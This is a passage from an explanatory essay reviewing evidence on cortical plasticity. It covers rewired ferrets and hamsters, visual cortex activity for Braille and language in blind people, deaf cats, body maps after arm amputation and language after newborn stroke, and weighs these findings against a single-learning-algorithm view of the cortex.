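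*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reproduces results from one ferret that rule out the possibility that the animals were still using what was left of the ordinary visual route in the rewired hemisphere. Destroying the visual thalamus on the rewired side made no significant difference to how well the ferret detected lights. Destroying the rewired A1 severely impaired its detection of lights, but it could still detect sounds, presumably with the other hemisphere. The rewired ferrets could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones, though their acuity was lower than with the normal visual pathway.

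The result rules out the idea that A1 can only serve hearing. The ferrets treated the new signal as more like a light than a sound, but this doesn't show what they experienced, so Mind Hacks goes a bit too far in concluding that animals experience visual signals as visual wherever in the brain the signals are first processed. The ferrets had also lived with the rewired pathway since birth, so the rest of the brain had plenty of time to learn that a certain kind of activity in A1 went with things they could see using the other hemisphere. Sur was fairly cautious, telling MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn* that the environment does not "write on a blank slate".

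### Hamsters and mice

The hamsters had to do more than notice a light. Desgent and Ptito review work in which rewired hamsters with no visual cortex learned visual discrimination tasks as well as normal hamsters did. When the researchers then destroyed the auditory cortex, the hamsters lost this ability and behaved much like hamsters that had no visual cortex and had not been rewired. Matching normal animals is a stronger result than the ferrets' reduced acuity, but the tasks may have been easy enough to do with coarse vision.

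Other experimenters guided fibres from the eye into the part of the thalamus that serves touch. Cells in the touch cortex then became selective for the angle and direction of visual stimuli, just as cells in A1 had. The ability to take on visual processing is therefore not unique to the auditory system.

In 2004 Sur's and Susumu Tonegawa's laboratories reported an experiment on rewired mice, described in MIT News' *Adult brain shows more plasticity than previously believed*. Normal mice learn to fear a sound after a single pairing with a shock, but need many more pairings to fear a light. The rewired mice learned to fear the light more quickly. The signal went from the auditory thalamus to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that handles learned fear. Since this route did not depend on the cortex, the result is not evidence for a cortical algorithm. It shows why the lesions in ferrets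 and hamsters were necessary, since a rewired animal can learn something new without using the cortex.

### Three criteria for reorganisation

Tamar Makin and John Krakauer, both neuroscientists, argue that researchers have been too quick to say that the cortex reorganises itself. They would use the word only if a change meets three criteria:

- The area gains a new input, or a new output in the case of motor cortex.
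- It performs a new computation, one that the same area does not perform in a normal animal.
- The new input and computation make a difference to what the animal can do.

The ferrets come closer than most cases. Surgery clearly gave their auditory cortex a new input, though the novelty is a matter of degree, because *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (2009) reports that 15 to 20 per cent of neurons in the primary auditory areas are sensitive to visual stimuli even in ferrets that haven't been rewired. The orientation map looks like a new computation, and the lesions show that A1 was needed for the behaviour.

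Makin and Krakauer nevertheless reject the case. An animal can detect a light without knowing the angle of anything, so the light test did not show that the ferrets used their new map. They think A1 was applying a generic computation, signal detection, to an unfamiliar input. This is a fair criticism of the light test, but it is less convincing against the rest of the work, since the ferrets could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones and the hamsters learned to tell visual stimuli apart. A better test would be to train rewired ferrets to distinguish horizontal stripes from vertical ones and then remove A1.

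Makin and Krakauer's verdict is less of a problem for cortical uniformity than the title of their paper suggests. They doubt that A1 acquired a new computation because they think A1 and V1 were doing similar things to begin with. They quote von Melchner and colleagues' own suggestion that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". If the whole cortex ran one computation, no area could meet the second criterion, because it would have no new computation to acquire. Someone who believes in uniformity should therefore expect researchers to find no reorganisation in this strict sense. Makin and Krakauer differ from such a person over how much of the cortex shares the operation.

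### Would it work in prefrontal cortex?

The ferret and hamster experiments all sent visual input to another primary sensory area. These areas share many features, including a strong thalamic signal to layer 4 and circuits that amplify it. Prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is built differently. Marcus and colleagues note that its pyramidal cells have up to 23 times as many spines as those in primary visual areas. Spines are the tiny bumps where most excitatory connections are made. Some prefrontal connections also grow stronger during a rapid burst of signals, whereas most excitatory connections in the cortex grow weaker. This strengthening may help prefrontal cortex hold information after the stimulus has gone.

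Pallas Lab takes the ferret results to mean that circuits across different cortical areas are "actually very similar". The results support this for primary sensory areas, but nobody knows whether prefrontal cortex would do the same. As of 2014, Marcus and colleagues knew of no published report of anyone successfully routing vision there. They treat this as indirect evidence that areas are not generally interchangeable, but the evidence is weak because there may have been few attempts or none. Makin and Krakauer still called it an open question in 2023.

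The experiment would be more informative if it succeeded than if it failed. If prefrontal cells given input from the eye early in life became selective for edges, and the animal could then see with them, that would be very hard to reconcile with the specialised-areas reading. It would also extend the ferret result to the kind of cortex that matters most for planning. A failure might only mean that the eye's fibres did not grow into the right part of the thalamus, or that the signal arrived too weak or too late. For now, the rewiring experiments support step (a) only for perception.

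### Learned or switched on?

Even within the primary sensory areas, visual signals may only have switched on an inherited programme in A1, as in Zhu's stem-cell analogy, without A1 learning to see in any general sense. Practically every cell in the body carries the whole genome, so A1 contains the instructions for building V1. Evolution would not have had to prepare for rewiring, because if signals from the eye normally start the programme in V1, they might also start it elsewhere.

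If visual input switched on a built-in visual programme in A1, the trigger was probably the pattern of activity in the incoming fibres, not a chemical marker of vision, because those fibres still came from the auditory thalamus. That is possible, but learning explains the wiring somewhat better. Sharma and colleagues found that connections in rewired A1 were a mixture of auditory and visual patterns. A learning rule that receives visual signals through auditory wiring should produce such a mixture, whereas the simplest kind of switch would produce one pattern or the other. However, a visual programme running in tissue built for sound might produce a poor copy of V1, which would look much like this mixture.

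Sharma and colleagues cite work showing that raising animals surrounded by stripes can alter how cells in ordinary V1 respond to different angles, so input there does more than trigger built-in development. Yet animals whose two eyes have never seen at the same time still develop closely matching maps for each eye, which suggests that V1 has some built-in plan for the map. If A1 lacks that plan, or has only a rough version, that would explain both its well-tuned cells and its untidy map. This explanation combines learning and inheritance, as the shared-template reading does.

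Even if A1 did learn, its edge-detecting cells would not show which rule it used, since the various algorithms that Saxe and co-authors compared gave similar results. To rule out an inherited programme, experimenters could feed A1 signals with a regular structure that no natural sense produces, and see whether its cells came to represent that structure. They should if A1 is a general learner, but not if it only chooses among inherited programmes.

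## Visual cortex in blind people and auditory cortex in deaf animals

The ferret experiments could not show whether auditory cortex had learned to process images or had only activated an inherited visual programme. Reading by touch is a better test in one respect, because it is too recent for evolution to have produced a programme for it. Sadato (2005), in *How the Blind "See" Braille*, traces the raised-dot alphabet to the 1820s, when Louis Braille simplified a French military code. Blindness and deafness also remove a sense without brain surgery, so the brain's own wiring determines which signals reach the cortex that has lost its usual input.

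### Braille in the visual cortex

In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues reported that V1 becomes active when people who went blind early in life read Braille. They used positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer in the blood to show where blood flow, and so presumably brain activity, has risen. *Neural networks for Braille reading by the blind* (Sadato, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 1998) describes the method more fully. Eight proficient readers ran an index finger over strings of eight Braille letters, with a new string every 2.4 seconds, and spoke when they came across a rare non-word among words or a rare word among non-words. V1 was more active than at rest in both hemispheres, whichever hand they used.

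Reading also involves moving a finger and feeling a texture, so a comparison with rest could not show what V1 was responding to. The team therefore asked six other blind people and ten sighted people to judge by touch whether two grooves had the same angle or the same width, and to compare raised capital letters. V1 activity rose above its resting level in the blind group and fell below it in the sighted group, although the two groups were about equally accurate (93 and 87 per cent correct). In the 1996 experiment, simple touch that required no judgement had not activated visual areas in either group, according to the National Institute for Physiological Sciences' *Profile of Norihiro Sadato*.

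V1 therefore seemed to be involved in telling shapes apart by touch, but its activity did not differ significantly between words and non-words, so the experiment provided no evidence that it was processing language. Braille is a recent invention, but telling small shapes apart is close to what V1 does in sighted people. This result is consistent with all three readings of the cortex, because even a specialised shape area might do its usual job with signals from the fingers.

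Activity in a brain area during a task does not prove that the area contributes to the task. *Functional relevance of cross-modal plasticity in blind humans* (Cohen, Corwell, Hallett and colleagues, 1997) tested for a contribution with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head produces a magnetic pulse that sets off a current in the cortex underneath and briefly disrupts its activity. The team stimulated the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, which contains V1 and most other visual areas, while people identified Braille or raised Roman letters by touch. People who had been blind from an early age made more errors on both and said that the characters felt distorted. Sighted people did no worse on the touch task, although similar stimulation is known to disrupt their vision.

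Makin and Krakauer are not convinced. The stimulation doubled the number of Braille errors compared with pulses fired into the air, but it also disrupted reading more than stimulation over the part of the cortex that serves the reading hand. They find it implausible that visual cortex would matter more for touch than touch cortex does, and they point out that the effects of repeated pulses spread beyond the target. The first objection is weakened by the possibility that the pulses reached touch cortex less effectively, but the spreading is a real problem for any claim about V1 in particular.

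A stroke does not spread in this way. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* describes a blind woman, an expert Braille reader, who completely lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged her occipital cortex on both sides. But Silson, Gouws and colleagues (2022), in *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2022 Meeting*, studied a man with very poor sight, known as S, who reads Braille by touch and hugely magnified print by eye. Parts of his visual cortex respond when he feels Braille characters, yet TMS indicated that he did not need those parts to tell the characters apart. So the occipital cortex probably contributes to Braille reading in people who have been blind since childhood, but a brain scan alone cannot establish this for any particular person or patch of cortex.

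TMS can also produce sensations. *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2008) describes stimulating the occipital cortex of blindfolded sighted people, who reported only flashes of light, and of blind Braille readers, some of whom instead felt touches on their fingers. Which finger they felt depended on where the pulse landed. Because people can describe what they feel, this is better evidence than the ferret experiments against the old view that each brain area always produces the same kind of sensation.

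### Sentences and sums

Language is a much harder test, because it has little in common with detecting edges. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2011), in *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults*, scanned people with functional MRI (fMRI), which infers activity from changes in blood oxygen. Earlier experiments had mostly compared a demanding language task with an easier control, so extra activity might have reflected effort or memory. Bedny and her colleagues made the sentences the easiest condition. Their participants listened to five kinds of recording and performed a memory task on each:

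| Recording | Real words | Grammar | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Yes | Yes | 82% |
| Nonsense words in grammatical sentences | No | Yes | 80% |
| Lists of words | Yes | No | 80% |
| Speech played backwards | No | No | 76% |
| Lists of nonsense words | No | No | 72% |

The effect of grammar is the combined response to sentences and grammatical nonsense, minus the combined response to word lists and lists of nonsense words. The effect of word meaning is the combined response to sentences and word lists, minus the combined response to grammatical nonsense and lists of nonsense words. Both effects were positive in classic language areas, as expected. In people born blind, both were also positive in three regions of the left occipital cortex, one of them close to V1. If these regions had been responding to difficulty, both effects should have been negative. A region in the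 right occipital cortex that responded to sound showed no preference for language.

Bedny and her colleagues concluded that a brain area can take part in language without the built-in circuitry of the classic language areas. Those classic areas behaved much the same in blind and sighted people, so the visual cortex was joining a working language system, and nobody has shown that it could run one alone.

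Arithmetic seems to recruit a different part of the occipital cortex. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* (Tian, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier experiments that located it, which tested 23 blind and 18 sighted adults. Participants heard pairs of equations or sentences and judged whether the two were equivalent. In blind people, relative to sighted people, one occipital region responded more to equations than to sentences. Another region responded more to sentences than to lists of nonsense words. A third was most active when participants had to hold back a response to a tone, a task with no words. A review, *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), adds that activity during arithmetic depends on how hard the problems are.

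The visual cortex of blind children responds to language even before they learn Braille. Bedny and Rebecca Saxe tested blind children, some of whom had not yet learned Braille, as MIT News reports. All 19 children, aged 4 to 17, had similar language activity in the visual cortex, and learning Braille did not increase it, according to Neuroscience News' *The Plastic Brain*. This is evidence against the idea that Braille recruits the visual cortex first, because it requires fine discrimination, and that the response to language develops from there. The response must therefore develop in some other way, before the age of four.

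Connected speech also has its own effect on the visual cortex of blind people. Neuroscience News' *How the brain repurposes unused regions* describes an experiment by Loiotile, Cusack and Bedny (2019) in which blind and sighted people listened to the same stories. Activity in the visual cortex rose and fell in step among the blind listeners, but not among the sighted ones. It matched less closely when the experimenters shuffled the sentences or played the recording backwards.

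It is less clear what the visual cortex does with all this. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* tested whether activity patterns showed which of several similar words a person had heard. Early visual areas in blind people responded to the words, but the patterns carried little information about fine differences in meaning. These areas may deal with whole sentences instead. Xiao and colleagues note that stronger occipital activity goes with better performance on grammatical tasks, and in *Enhanced performance on a sentence comprehension task in congenitally blind adults*, 25 people born blind did better than 52 sighted people at working out who did what to whom. But a lifetime of relying on speech could make blind people better listeners without any contribution from V1.

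If the visual cortex really does process grammar, that is strong evidence against the specialised-areas reading. It also supports the single-algorithm reading for a kind of task where the ferret experiments provided no support. Signals from the language areas could still be switching on an inherited programme in visual tissue. That explanation is harder to extend to written equations and the rules for manipulating them, because people invented these recently, though the brain may process them using an older sense of quantity.

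### The same task or a new one?

Some researchers explain these findings with a task-preserving account, in which an area keeps its usual kind of task and only the sense that feeds it changes. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to local circuits suited to certain features, such as shape, location or motion, whichever sense supplies them, and to connections that link each area to particular networks from early in life. Others favour a pluripotent account, in which young cortex can take on a very wide range of tasks and specialises according to the signals it receives. On this account, when the eyes send no signals, input from the networks for language, number and self-control dominates the visual cortex, which learns to process it.

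If the task-preserving account is right, visual areas in blind people should respond to touch and sound roughly as they respond to sight in sighted people, and should have much the same connections. If the pluripotent account is right, those areas should have unusually strong links with frontal and language networks and take on tasks unrelated to space or shape. Both changes should be greater in people blind from birth than in people who lost their sight as adults.

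Plenty of evidence suggests that visual areas outside V1 keep their usual tasks in blind people. The middle temporal area (MT), which responds to moving images in sighted people, responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people. An area that normally responds to pictures of bodies also responds when blind people feel models of hands, or when they perceive whole bodies through a sensory-substitution device, which converts camera images into sound or touch. *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness* reports that people born blind who trained on such a device had occipital activity closely resembling that of sighted people judging shapes by eye. Visual imagery is an unlikely explanation, because these people had never seen anything.

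Makin and Krakauer describe a more detailed comparison that used sounds from different categories of natural objects. Researchers measured how similar the activity patterns for each pair of categories were in a region on the underside of the visual cortex. The table of similarities for blind people listening to sounds resembled the one for sighted people looking at pictures. In sighted people, the region also carried some information about the sounds, though less. The region seems to sort objects by category, whether people see or hear them.

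This evidence fits the shared-template reading. It also fits the specialised-areas reading, if areas specialise in tasks rather than senses. But it does not rule out a single algorithm. If MT is already connected to networks that track where things are going, it could learn to track motion from whatever signals were available, even with the same learning rule as every other area. An area may therefore keep its task only because its connections are preserved.

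A brain area can also respond similarly in blind and sighted people while performing different tasks. One patch of the left visual cortex, the visual word form area, recognises written words in sighted people and becomes active when blind people read Braille. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that in blind people it may be processing the sounds or meanings of speech. *The reading brain* describes another possibility, that top-down signals from the language system activate the area, particularly in people who remember what letters looked like.

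### Unmasking

Makin and Krakauer think both accounts may overstate how much blindness changes the cortex. Visual areas in sighted people already receive weak signals from other senses, which visual input normally masks. If the eyes stop sending signals, inhibition may weaken and cells may amplify their remaining inputs to keep their activity steady. An experimenter would then see a strong response to touch in an area that had always received some touch signals. For this reason, Makin and Krakauer doubt that the visual cortex of blind people meets their criteria for reorganisation.

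Two experiments on sighted people lend their objection some support. *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* blindfolded volunteers from Monday morning to Friday afternoon and gave them four to six hours of Braille lessons a day. Their early visual cortex came to respond to touch, then went back to normal. Five days is too short to grow much new long-distance wiring, so the route from touch to visual cortex must already have existed. In *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers*, sighted adults took a Braille course, and afterwards their response to reading by touch was strongest in the visual word form area.

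Unmasking is a good explanation of why visual cortex responds to touch at all. Xiao and colleagues reply that it does not seem enough to explain responses that depend on the task or its difficulty. Strengthening a faint signal should not by itself make one patch of cortex respond more to grammatical sentences and another to equations.

The reply works against the simplest kind of unmasking, but a more elaborate version could still be true. The frontal language areas might do all the sentence processing and send the results back to the visual cortex, where cells would then respond more to sentences than to nonsense. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the visual cortex adds something the frontal areas lack. TMS of the occipital cortex does make blind people worse at some verbal tasks, but this is suggestive at best, since the effects of TMS can spread to connected areas.

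Xiao and colleagues describe an experiment that compared hard and easy versions of several tasks in the same blind people. Difficulty increased activity across much of the occipital cortex on both sides, and the places that responded most in one task tended to respond most in the others. The blind visual cortex may therefore have joined a general network for demanding tasks, with no special role in language or arithmetic. The best evidence that this is not the whole explanation is that Bedny's sentences were easier than the controls and still produced more activity. Xiao and colleagues add that comparisons of hard with easy tasks were not designed to detect preferences for a particular kind of content. Both kinds of response could easily exist in the same tissue.

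Ordinary learning rules might be enough to produce such preferences. *Visual cortex recruitment during language processing in blind individuals* attributes the language response to Hebbian learning, on the basis of a computer model. One possible mechanism is competition between the connections to each visual cell, whose total strength is limited. In a sighted child, the connections from the eyes carry strong signals and take up most of that strength. In a blind child, the eyes send no signals, so connections that carry language are more often active when the cell fires, and they grow stronger. If so, the same rule would produce a visual area in one child and an area that helps with language in another, as the single-algorithm reading predicts, though the shared-template reading also allows this outcome.

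### Visual cortex at two weeks old

Nearly all this work compares blind adults with sighted adults. In March 2026 Tian and colleagues added infants to test whether the sighted brain is the starting point from which the blind one departs. They compared 30 adults born blind, 50 blindfolded sighted adults and 475 infants, most of them only a few weeks old. The team measured functional connectivity, the correlation r between the activity of two areas over time while a person rests. It ranges from close to 0 for unrelated areas to close to 1 for areas whose activity rises and falls together.

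They looked first at secondary visual areas, which lie beyond V1 and include the regions that respond to language, arithmetic and self-control in blind people. In sighted adults, these areas were more strongly connected to touch, movement and hearing areas than to prefrontal cortex. In blind adults, the connections with prefrontal cortex were stronger, and the infants resembled the blind adults. Across all the connections, the infants' pattern correlated at 0.72 with that of blind adults and 0.52 with that of sighted adults. Growing up with sight apparently strengthens the links between visual areas and the other senses and weakens the links with prefrontal cortex.

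In V1, by contrast, the infants' pattern was about equally similar to that of both adult groups (0.65 for blind adults and 0.59 for sighted), so both vision and blindness probably change V1's connections. In blind adults, visual areas were also much more strongly linked to the prefrontal cortex in the same hemisphere than in the opposite one. The infants resembled sighted adults in this respect. Tian and colleagues suspect that the imbalance arises because blind people regularly use the visual cortex for language, which mostly occupies one hemisphere.

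These results support both sides. Sighted infants already have connections between visual and prefrontal areas, so the connections that bring language to the visual cortex of blind people are probably not new, as Makin and Krakauer would expect. But a general-purpose learner would also need such connections, because it can only learn from signals that reach it. The finer pattern of connections favours learning. In blind adults, the occipital region for language is most strongly connected to the prefrontal region for language, and the regions for arithmetic are paired in the same way. The infants' connections were much less specific, although the occipital region that handles arithmetic in blind adults already showed a bias towards the prefrontal region for arithmetic.

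This evidence is limited because two areas can be correlated when a third drives both, and resting activity cannot show whether an infant's visual cortex responds to speech. The areas may also sit in slightly different places in infant brains, which would make fine differences harder to detect. The infants' time since birth ranged from zero to nearly 20 weeks and made no detectable difference, so the change that vision brings must come later, perhaps over months or years.

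Other features of the visual cortex barely depend on sight. Xiao and colleagues report that connections in V1 and neighbouring areas preserve a map of the visual field even in people born without eyes. V1's connections to frontal areas, by contrast, vary more among people born blind than among sighted people, and their strength is related to years of education. The shared-template reading predicts roughly this combination of a fixed local layout and long-range connections that depend on experience.

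### Losing sight later

V1 seems to take on new work only when blindness begins early, which suggests that it does not learn equally well at every age. In a 2002 fMRI experiment that Sadato reviews, judging shapes by touch activated V1 in people who had lost their sight before the age of 16 but suppressed it in people who had lost their sight later. Other visual areas were active in both groups. In a follow-up to the TMS experiment, stimulation likewise disrupted touch in people who had gone blind early but not in those who had gone blind late.

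Sadato also concludes that touch signals probably reach V1 through other cortical areas, because touching something with the right hand activates V1 on both sides, whereas the thalamus on each side handles touch from only the opposite half of the body. The other visual areas probably receive the signals first, so V1 may come near the end of the processing sequence in a blind person instead of at its usual place at the start.

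The division is at least as sharp for language. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2011), in *A Sensitive Period for Language in the Visual Cortex*, compared people born blind with people who went blind later. In both groups, part of the visual cortex became more active while they prepared an answer, whether they had heard a sentence or speech played backwards. Only the people born blind had areas in the left occipital cortex that responded more to sentences than to backwards speech. Pant, Kanjlia and Bedny (2019), in *A sensitive period in the neural phenotype of language in blind individuals*, similarly compared 22 people born blind with 16 who had lost their sight as adults. Across such studies, Xiao and colleagues find that people born blind have stronger or more specific occipital responses to language and arithmetic.

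However, some people who lose their sight later develop a response to voices in a region that normally recognises faces, and some responses to categories of sound are similar in people who lost their sight early and people who lost it later. Early visual cortex also responded to touch in sighted adult volunteers after five days of blindfolding, though V1 did not in people who had been blind for years after losing their sight in adulthood. The volunteers' intensive Braille lessons may explain some of the difference.

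Overall, late blindness is more likely to change how strongly visual areas respond to other senses than to give those areas a new function. We would expect this if η, the learning rate in Hebb's rule, fell with age, or if years of seeing had already committed most connections to vision. The pattern is therefore consistent with a single algorithm, but an engineer copying the cortex would also have to copy a schedule for when each part learns.

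### Deaf cats

Researchers can only disturb cortical areas in blind people briefly, from outside the skull, but in animals they can switch an area off by cooling it and then let it warm up again. Stephen Lomber, Alex Meredith and Andrej Kral did this in 2010 with three adult cats born deaf and three hearing cats. Makin and Krakauer describe the experiment in detail. It began with a long series of visual tests, which showed that the deaf cats had ordinary sight except that they were better at detecting movement and at locating things far out to the side, at least 60 degrees from the centre of view.

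The experimenters then cooled parts of the auditory cortex in turn. A later experiment did the same with three cats that had been deaf since they were eight days old, testing whether they turned towards a light. Together the two experiments gave these results:

| Area cooled | Usual role in hearing cats | Effect on vision in deaf cats |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior auditory field | Locating sounds | Lost their advantage in locating things far to the side |
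| Dorsal zone | Processing where sounds are | Lost their advantage in detecting movement |
| Field of the anterior ectosylvian sulcus | Turning towards sounds | Almost stopped turning towards lights on the opposite side |
| A1 | Early processing of sound | None |

Cooling the same areas did not harm the vision of hearing cats, so the effect in deaf cats was not simply due to cold spreading into visual cortex. In the 2010 experiment, cooling each area affected only one of the two enhanced skills, and the deaf cats' performance fell to the hearing cats' level, not below it. The auditory areas had improved on vision that the visual cortex already provided. When the later team cooled a visual area involved in detecting things, both deaf and hearing cats stopped responding to lights.

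This is good evidence that cortical areas keep their tasks when a different sense supplies their input. An area that locates sounds helped deaf cats locate things by sight, and two of the three areas contained cells that respond to visual stimuli even in hearing cats. The dorsal zone fits slightly less well, because its usual role is spatial and the skill it improved was detecting movement, but the two are closely related. Each experiment used three deaf cats, so the general pattern is more certain than the exact role of each area. The shared-template reading explains this pattern well, and so does a version of the specialised-areas reading in which each area specialises in a task, whichever sense supplies the data.

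A1 is the most interesting case because it helped the rewired ferrets to see but not the deaf cats. The ferrets' A1 received signals from the eyes, while the cats' A1 had no comparable source of visual input. A single algorithm would produce the same contrast, since an area can learn to process visual signals only if they reach it. The cat results show that auditory areas differ in the functions they take on after deafness, but not whether this is due to the tissue or its connections.

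### When sight or hearing returns

If another task had completely taken over the idle cortex, restoring the missing sense should do little good at first. Makin and Krakauer cite children as old as 12 who gained sight when surgeons removed dense cataracts they were born with. The children could see something straight away, and they experienced an illusion in which converging lines, like railway tracks, make one bar look longer than another. Some light had probably reached their eyes before surgery and may have helped their visual cortex develop, though studies of fish suggest that functional visual circuits can form without any activity.

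Early blindness has lasting effects. AudiologyOnline reports that a short period without sight soon after birth alters the brain areas that process vision, even if doctors restore sight well before the child's first birthday. People who gain sight as adults also have trouble combining it with their other senses, according to Tian and colleagues. This fits their finding that visual experience builds up the connections between visual areas and the other senses.

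In deaf people, the best evidence comes from cochlear implants, devices that turn sound into electrical signals and feed them to the auditory nerve. Children born profoundly deaf can learn to understand speech with an implant. They benefit most if they receive it before they are a year old, but Makin and Krakauer note that children over seven can still gain a reasonable amount of hearing. Researchers have also compared the dorsal zone's responses to an implant in cats born deaf and in hearing cats. The auditory responses were about the same in both groups. Visual responses were more common in the deaf cats than in the hearing cats, but auditory responses still far outnumbered them.

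So cortex that has spent years without its usual sense stays largely ready for it. A blank, general-purpose sheet would not favour sound after years without any unless its connections from the ear had survived. They evidently do survive, and genes probably build most of them. Both the shared-template reading and a single algorithm running on inherited wiring can explain the recovery, but the implant results count against any version of the single-algorithm reading in which experience also has to build the connections.

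## Arm amputation and early brain damage

Amputation deprives a small, precisely mapped patch of cortex of its usual input, so any takeover of that patch should be easier to see than after blindness or deafness, which deprive large regions. The primary touch cortex on each side of the brain maps the opposite half of the body. The feet are represented near the top of the head, the hand about halfway down, and the lips below the hand.

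In the early 1980s Michael Merzenich, Jon Kaas and their colleagues recorded from this map in adult monkeys while touching their skin. After they cut a nerve from the hand or removed a finger, cells that had responded to the missing skin began to respond to the skin next to it. These changes covered a millimetre or two. In 1991 Tim Pons and colleagues reported a much larger change in macaques that had lived for about 12 years with the sensory nerves from one arm cut. More than a centimetre of cortex that normally serves the hand and arm responded to touches on the face.

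Scans of human amputees seemed to show similar changes. *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* (Makin, Scholz and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier reports that the lips' place on the map had moved by 15 mm on average, and that larger shifts went with worse phantom pain (pain felt in the missing limb). Learning a new computation is one of Makin and Krakauer's three criteria for reorganisation, and the monkeys' cortex need not have done so, because the hand and the face both send touch signals. The readiness of adult cortex to switch to whatever input is available therefore doesn't by itself show that it is a general learner.

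### Three people before and after

The human studies had compared amputees with other people, so nobody knew what an amputee's own map had looked like before the operation. For *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025), Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues spent seven years recruiting people who were about to lose an arm. Of 18 candidates, three completed the procedure. The team scanned each twice before the amputation and again three and six months after it. One returned after a year and a half and another after five years. Sixteen people with both arms had four scans on the same six-month schedule.

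In the scanner, participants tapped one finger at a time, pursed their lips or curled their toes. After amputation, the three amputees tapped their phantom fingers. All of them still felt the missing hand vividly and could move its fingers at will, and muscles in what remained of the arm contracted when they did. Merely imagining the movement did not activate the cortex in the same way.

The team then used a decoder, a program that identifies which finger someone is moving based on the pattern of activity in the touch cortex. They trained it on scans from before the amputation and tested it on scans from afterwards, and also did the reverse.

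| Person | Reason for amputation | Match between each finger's patterns before and six months after (correlation) | Last scan | Decoder accuracy at last scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Malformed blood vessels | 0.68 to 0.90 | 1.5 years | 90% |
| P2 | Tumour | 0.80 to 0.85 | 5 years | 67% |
| P3 | Repeated fractures | 0.88 to 0.91 | 6 months | 89% |

All three accuracies were well above chance. P2's was lower, probably because earlier operations had left the fingers hard to control. The decoder also did relatively badly on P2's scans before the amputation. The lip area of the cortex had not expanded into the hand area in any participant. It also had not expanded in 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier, so a slow expansion is unlikely too.

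Three people is a small sample, and the control group's scans stopped at six months. Some analyses also suggested that the fingers of the missing hand had become slightly harder to tell apart. A more basic limit is that the map might be less stable in an amputee who felt no phantom hand. A phantom finger sends no touch signals, so the activity presumably comes from the brain's own commands to move it. Schone and colleagues conclude that such internal signals can maintain the map in adults.

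### How the face seemed to win

Schone and colleagues attribute much of the older evidence to winner-takes-all mapping. In this method, the experimenter stimulates one body part after another and labels each spot on the cortex with the part that produces the strongest response there. For example, a spot that responds to the hand with a strength of 10, to the face with 2 and to the foot with 1 gets the label "hand". After an amputation, nobody can touch the hand, so the face produces the strongest response and the label changes to "face", although the spot responds to the face exactly as before. Monkeys cannot report a phantom hand, so the experimenters had no reason to include one in the comparison.

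Some of the change in monkeys was probably real. But *Complex pattern of facial remapping in somatosensory cortex* (Root, Muret et al., 2022) cites later recordings that trace much of it to the brainstem, which relays touch signals to the cortex. If so, the cortex was mostly responding in its usual way to altered input.

Researchers had also concentrated on the wrong part of the human face. They looked for a shift in the lips' area of the cortex because the lower face borders the hand in the monkey's map. Root and colleagues scanned 22 people with two hands, 17 amputees and 21 people born with one hand, and found that the forehead borders the hand in the human map. They found little sign that either the forehead or the lips had moved into the missing hand's area in amputees. Makin and colleagues had earlier found that the lips' area had shifted by 7.8 mm, measured along the unfolded cortex,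 but it did not reach the hand area, and the size of the shift was unrelated to phantom pain.

Makin and Krakauer describe a similar result in mice. Researchers used a small stroke to destroy the cluster of cells in touch cortex that serves one whisker. The number of neighbouring cells that responded to that whisker did not increase. Cells that already responded to it began to respond more strongly, but only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on that one.

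The findings are quite different in people born without a hand. In the scans by Root and colleagues, activity for the lips and tongue had shifted towards the missing hand's area, while activity for the forehead had shifted away from it. If neighbouring areas simply expanded into unused cortex, the forehead's area should have expanded first because it is the closest part of the face area. Earlier studies found that the legs and the remaining part of the arm also activate the missing hand's area. People with one hand use their mouth, legs and remaining arm for things that others do with two hands, so practice may determine which inputs the area comes to process, though nobody has confirmed this.

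### Learning early and keeping the result

Stable maps in adults are evidence against the idea that the cortex constantly reassigns unused areas. They are much weaker evidence against a common learning algorithm, because a system can learn almost anything when young and then keep what it learned.

Hebb's rule, Δw = η·x·y, shows how a learning rule could leave the hand's connections intact after an amputation. If the learning rate η falls with age, adult connections will barely change. Even if η stays high, a nerve from the missing hand has x = 0, so Δw is also zero and silence alone does not erase the connection. Attempts to move the phantom fingers also keep activating the right groups of cells together. But under a rule that made connections compete, the face would gradually take over some of the hand's area, so the evidence from amputees suggests that any such competition is weak in adults.

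Age makes a large difference elsewhere in the cortex. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for several months, the great majority of the V1 cells they recorded afterwards responded only to the other eye. Closing an adult cat's eye had far less effect. Makin and Krakauer point out that most V1 cells normally receive signals from both eyes, so the kittens' cells may only have strengthened an input they already had. Even so, a map can be very sensitive to input in infancy and hardly change later, so its stability in adults is little evidence of how it formed. Brain damage around birth is a better test, because it shows whether other tissue can learn a job it would not normally do.

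### Language after a stroke at birth

A large stroke in the left hemisphere often causes lasting language problems in adults. About one baby in 4,000 has a stroke around the time of birth, according to Georgetown University Medical Center's *After Stroke in an Infant's Brain* (2022). It describes a study in which Elissa Newport and colleagues tested 15 people, aged 9 to 26, who had had medium to large left-hemisphere strokes as newborns. These participants and their healthy siblings all completed the language tasks almost perfectly. The siblings processed sentences in the left hemisphere, while 14 of the 15 stroke participants clearly did so in the right. The remaining participant had had the smallest stroke.

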